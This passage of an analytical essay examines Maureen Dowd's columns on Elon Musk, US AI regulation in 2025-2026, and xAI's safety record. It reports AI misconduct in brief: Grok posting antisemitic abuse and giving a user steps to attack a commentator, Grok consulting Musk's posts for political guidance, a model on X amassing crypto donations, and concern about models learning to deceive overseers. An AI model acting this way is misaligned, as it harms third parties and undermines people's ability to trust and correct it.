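Some of this was wrong when she said it. Washington had discussed AI regulation a good deal under President Biden, whose 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In his first week, he also fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate abuses inside federal agencies. She was right that oversight was shrinking, but she blamed DOGE too much for decisions Trump made himself.

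Contrary to Dowd's expectations, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI from Trump's budget bill. She acknowledged this that September, in the column published as *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI*, but wrote that Congress had "barely" roused itself, a grudging description of a nearly unanimous vote. UnHerd (2025) reported that the administration and technology lobbyists tried to revive the ban through a defence bill that November, and that its opponents ranged from progressive Democrats to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Trump was also threatening to sue states that passed their own AI laws. Many people were therefore looking out for the public, but they had won only the states' right to keep legislating.

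The federal government moved a little towards overseeing AI in June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) treated the order as a sharp change of direction. But the scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to block a model, as Tech Times noted in *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. While the framework was secret, the public could hardly check whether anyone was looking out for its interests.

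Members of Congress were meanwhile drafting binding laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a plan by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators went further in September, with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. The idea behind the ten-year ban had thus returned as part of a bargain in which the states would give up some power in exchange for federal rules. At the end of that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one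 on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

Dowd's complaint had also changed by her February 2026 column on researchers leaving the AI companies. She no longer said that nobody was discussing regulation, and wrote instead about the money behind its opponents, including $25 million Greg Brockman of OpenAI had given to support Trump and another $25 million on its way to a committee that fights politicians who favour regulating AI. This is a better argument than the one she made to Duchovny, because it explains why Congress talks about AI constantly but passes so little. It also depends much less on Musk. He left the government in May 2025, and Washington went without binding rules for at least another 18 months.

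The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI and to clarify when companies are liable for harm. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the bills face steep odds while Trump is president, because he has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked five companies, including OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, to report any cases of their AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. Democrats can compel executives to testify as soon as they control the committees.

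## How did she explain Musk building the technology he had warned about?

Dowd gave three explanations in about a year. In her 2025 interview with David Duchovny, she thought politics had distracted Musk from the danger of AI. That September she suggested that he wanted to rule the world, and by February 2026 she had decided that he and his peers had sold out for money. The desire for power fits his conduct best. But she left out Musk's own explanation, that somebody will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) with or without him, so he should take part. That argument works only if his company is more careful than its rivals, and xAI's safety record is worse than most of theirs.

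### From distraction to greed

In the Lemonada Media interview, Duchovny said that the 2017 profile had captured "almost an innocent Elon Musk". Dowd agreed that "we're never going back to this Elon Musk", but said "it's not even that he's so different". She thought his priorities had changed. He had once wanted to be "an advocate for humanity" and feared an AI that would improve itself and make people "the family pet". Now, she said, he was busy in Washington, where he had himself become "an existential threat to government", and so "he isn't paying attention".

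This was an odd thing to say, because Musk was paying plenty of attention to AI, though perhaps not to its dangers. He had owned an AI company, xAI, since 2023. It raised $12 billion in 2024 alone, according to Silverman (2025) in *Elon Musk's AI Grift*, a hostile article in The Nation.

By late September Dowd had tried the Grok companions, animated characters in xAI's chatbot that hold flirtatious conversations with users. Dowd (2025) described her encounters with them in *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look*, which the Irish Times ran as *Going to hell in a handcart pushed by sentient AI*. They included Ani, drawn in the style of Japanese animation, and Valentine, a "mysterious and passionate romantic character" with a British accent. Musk might call himself a "specist", meaning that he sides with humans, but she wrote that his chatbots would "pull humans further into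 screens", especially lonely young men who were already giving up on friendship and dating.

The charge is fair, but Musk had warned about extinction, not loneliness. Dowd turned to that danger by observing that a superintelligent AI "won't need to bother with human desires", and gave much of the rest of the column to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of superintelligence, and had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky compared Grok and other current models to "small, cute hatchling dragons" that will grow up and become smarter than people. Soares said that AI systems were already solving problems in ways nobody intended. They argued that a more capable system could release a lethal virus, deploy an army of robots or pay people to do what it wanted. They pointed to a model that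 somebody had connected to X, where it asked for donations and ended up with more than $51 million in cryptocurrency.

Yudkowsky and Soares want treaties like those against nuclear war, with air strikes on data centres as a last resort. Dowd thought there was little chance of stopping the industry while the president was so close to its leaders, but she agreed with their warning, writing, "An Armageddon is coming." In her final sentence, she wrote that Musk, Altman and others who had once worried about AI without a kill switch were racing ahead to become "the God Emperor of the Earth".

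The phrase is Yudkowsky's, and Dowd offered no evidence that it describes what Musk wants. It also seems to conflict with the book's title. If everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence, nobody gets to be emperor, so the people racing to build it must either think the book is wrong or have some other motive. Dowd did not ask which was true of Musk, though a desire for power might explain his actions only if he thinks he can control the technology.

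In February 2026, Dowd's explanation was money. She wrote that Musk "still cared about AI safety" when she interviewed him in 2017, implying that he no longer did. The debate then was whether AI would go to the dark side. Since then, she wrote, the "tech gods" had gone there themselves, "seduced by the billions to be made on AI, including on erotica", and had become "the biggest sellouts of all time".

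Most of Dowd's evidence concerned OpenAI. Altman had welcomed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and an executive in OpenAI's safety division had lost her job after complaining about it (OpenAI said she was dismissed for discriminating against a male colleague). Dowd's one example against Musk was that he had posted an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini to show off a new Grok feature, which people then used to remove the clothes from pictures of women. This is good evidence that he was reckless, but Dowd did not show that he did it for the money.

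Two weeks later, in *Real Despots Hijack Artificial Intelligence*, Dowd (2026) described Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as "one of the few in Silicon Valley advocating for humanity". She had described the younger Musk in almost the same words. She still seems to have faith in founders who worry about AI, even though Musk disappointed her.

### Which explanation fits?

If politics had only distracted Musk from AI safety, he should have returned to it after he left DOGE at the end of May 2025. A month later, as Silverman's article relates, Morgan Stanley announced that it had helped raise $10 billion for xAI, and in July the company launched a new model, Grok 4, without publishing any safety tests. Musk has since conceded part of Dowd's point. *Elon Musk Admits He Made a Huge Mistake With DOGE* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that he "got a little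 too involved in politics" and "got carried away, frankly". But the previous December, he had said that he should have been working on his companies instead of DOGE. Distraction also can't explain why he founded xAI two years before he went to Washington.

A greedy man would sell whatever people will pay for and oppose rules that cost him money. xAI's AI companions fit that description, as does the $300 a month it charged for its best version of Grok 4. The billions xAI was spending on chips and data centres are only weak evidence against greed, because by July 2025 it was reportedly planning a funding round that would value it at up to $200 billion. Musk's support for a strict AI safety bill in California is harder to reconcile with greed, since the bill would have imposed costs on xAI too.

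Someone who wanted power would care most about being first and in charge. He would accept losses, distrust anyone who got ahead of him, and like safety rules best when they slowed his rivals. Musk has acted much like this. He demanded "absolute control" of OpenAI in 2017 and, after failing to get it, eventually started a competitor. At the trial of his lawsuit, he asked jurors to distrust OpenAI's profit motive while running a for-profit AI company himself, a problem that Axios' *The death of AI idealism* pointed out. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected that many people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands".

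But a frightened man might do the same. If Musk sincerely believes that AI could destroy humanity, and trusts nobody else to build it, he will also want to be first and in charge. He gave Dowd the material for this explanation in 2017, when he told her about Marcus Aurelius and Caligula. Fear and ambition may not be separate motives for him, and we will probably never be able to tell from his conduct alone how much there is of each.

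### Musk's answer

Dowd did not give Musk's reasons for building AI in the interview or in her columns of September 2025 and February 2026. None of the three pieces mentions xAI by name. Readers learned that he made chatbots and had once feared AI, but not how he claimed to reconcile the two.

Musk's case starts with a failed attempt to pause AI development. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped. When he launched xAI that July, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but this did not seem realistic. At an event for startup founders in June 2025, he said he had dragged his feet on AI because he did not want to make *The Terminator* real. He said he then realised it was happening with or without him, and he would rather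 be a participant than a spectator.

The argument for taking part is serious. If Musk stays out, others will still build the dangerous machine, and he will have no say in how it works. If he takes part, he can hire safety researchers, try a different design and speak to governments as someone who knows the technology. The usual objection is that every new competitor makes the others hurry, and each can use the same excuse. The argument is especially hard for Musk to make because he has already tried this once. He helped found OpenAI as the careful alternative to Google, and by his own account it became another company chasing profit.

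He also has a theory about how to make AI safe. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk argues that an AI that cares about this would not wipe out humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. He adds that training an AI to say untrue things is dangerous. His favourite example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after its makers order it to conceal the mission's purpose.

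The part about curiosity is much weaker than the part about lying. People can't supervise a system that has learned to deceive them, and many safety researchers worry about this. But a biologist who finds mice interesting may still dissect them, and an AI could know everything about the universe without caring what happens to anyone in it. Soares had given Dowd part of this objection when he told her that AI does not need human emotions to "steer toward targets", but she did not apply it to Musk's theory. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* called Musk's claim that the mission promotes safety "incorrect".

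Musk's actions have also conflicted with the theory. In June 2025 he announced that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and delete the errors. The next month a researcher found that Grok was checking Musk's posts for political guidance. The researcher suspected that nobody had intended this, but an AI that consults its owner's opinions is poorly suited to finding the truth. It is also a small example of the danger Musk had described to Dowd, that a powerful technology would depend on the character of one man.

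In August 2026 Musk gave a bleaker version of his reasons to the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX must build it before other companies do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asked why it should matter who builds AI if nobody can control it.

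Musk has compared AI to a child genius who will outgrow its parents but may keep the values they taught it. On this view, it matters who builds the AI first because the builder teaches it its values. But the outcome then depends entirely on how careful the builder is, since nobody will be able to correct the mistakes later.

### How careful is xAI?

The best evidence for Musk's sincerity is his support for SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down completely, which is close to the kill switch Dowd has been asking for since 2021. OpenAI opposed the bill. That August, Musk wrote that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it, knowing that it would cover xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Dowd did not mention the bill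 in the interview or either of the two columns, though Musk's support for it is hard to reconcile with the view that he stopped caring about safety once there was money in AI.

The 2023 letter is weaker evidence because Musk stood to gain from the six-month pause it called for, though he may well have meant what he signed. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and a pause would have helped a newcomer catch up with OpenAI.

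xAI's written commitments have improved slowly. In xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated February, the company said that it would publish an updated version within three months. It took six. The August document, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), covers malicious use of AI and loss of control over it. For loss of control, the company set a limit on how often Grok could be dishonest on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The limit was less than one time in two, which AI Lab Watch called "crazy". It is a remarkably low standard for a company whose founder's whole theory of safety is that AI should tell the truth.

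xAI wrote a later version of its policy, the December *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), to comply with California's law on transparency in advanced AI. The June 2026 revision, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), draws on the European Union's code of practice and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. Outside rules seem to have influenced the company at least as much as Musk's fears did.

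In July 2026 a panel of seven experts gave xAI an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4, compared with 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.66 for Anthropic. It fell from fourth place to seventh out of nine. The panel found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it had no procedure linking a breach to a decision about releasing the model, so the thresholds were "effectively non-binding".

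These grades call for some caution because the panel relied mostly on public information, xAI was not among the five companies that answered its questionnaire, and the evidence stopped on 3 June, before xAI's latest revision. But the institute is unlikely to be biased against Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015 and signed the letter it published in 2023. The panel also gave none of his competitors more than a C plus. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened their commitments. Musk could reasonably say that the whole industry is careless, but he can't easily claim that he joined it to be more careful than his competitors.

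Grok's public failures support the same conclusion. In May 2025 Grok began inserting references to "white genocide" into replies about other subjects, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". On 8 July it called itself MechaHitler, posted antisemitic abuse and gave a user step-by-step instructions for finding and attacking a liberal commentator. The next day xAI released Grok 4 without safety documentation, which a researcher at Anthropic, a competitor, called "reckless". xAI later apologised for the posts without naming anyone responsible. The scandal did the company little harm. Within a week, the Defense Department announced that xAI was among four companies to receive contracts for AI services.

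Grok's makers could have looked for these failures before release and could fix them in days, unlike the runaway superintelligence that Musk fears. But a company that doesn't catch such problems in a chatbot gives little reason to trust it with a system it couldn't switch off. Silverman's article attributes the failures largely to Musk's campaign for an "anti-woke" AI, and if that is right, he was loosening the controls on purpose.

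The companions and image tools raise a more ordinary question about what xAI will sell. In January 2026 California ordered the company to stop creating and spreading sexual images of minors and of people who had not consented, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. Dowd wrote about the image feature a month later. In June a former engineer sued, claiming xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

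### xAI in late 2026

xAI is no longer a separate company. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order*, reported. The man who once called AI the biggest existential threat now describes SpaceX as a superintelligence company.

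Its models are competitive but don't lead the field. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 in September and reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal and chip-design tasks but trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. According to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the company also said the model had set records on two tests of whether an AI blocks requests for help with malicious biology and hacking. If those results hold up, they are an improvement on the release of Grok 4, which had no safety report.

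On 29 September Musk and five other technology leaders signed a White House accord that asks companies to set up internal controls and outside audits. These measures would fill some of the gaps the Future of Life Institute's panel had found at xAI, but the accord is voluntary.

On 1 December New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state's 83-page complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real people, including children in New Mexico, and that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. Maruf reported in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that xAI has sued a user whom it accuses of making such images in breach of its terms. New Mexico argues that the people who built and ran the tool are also at fault.
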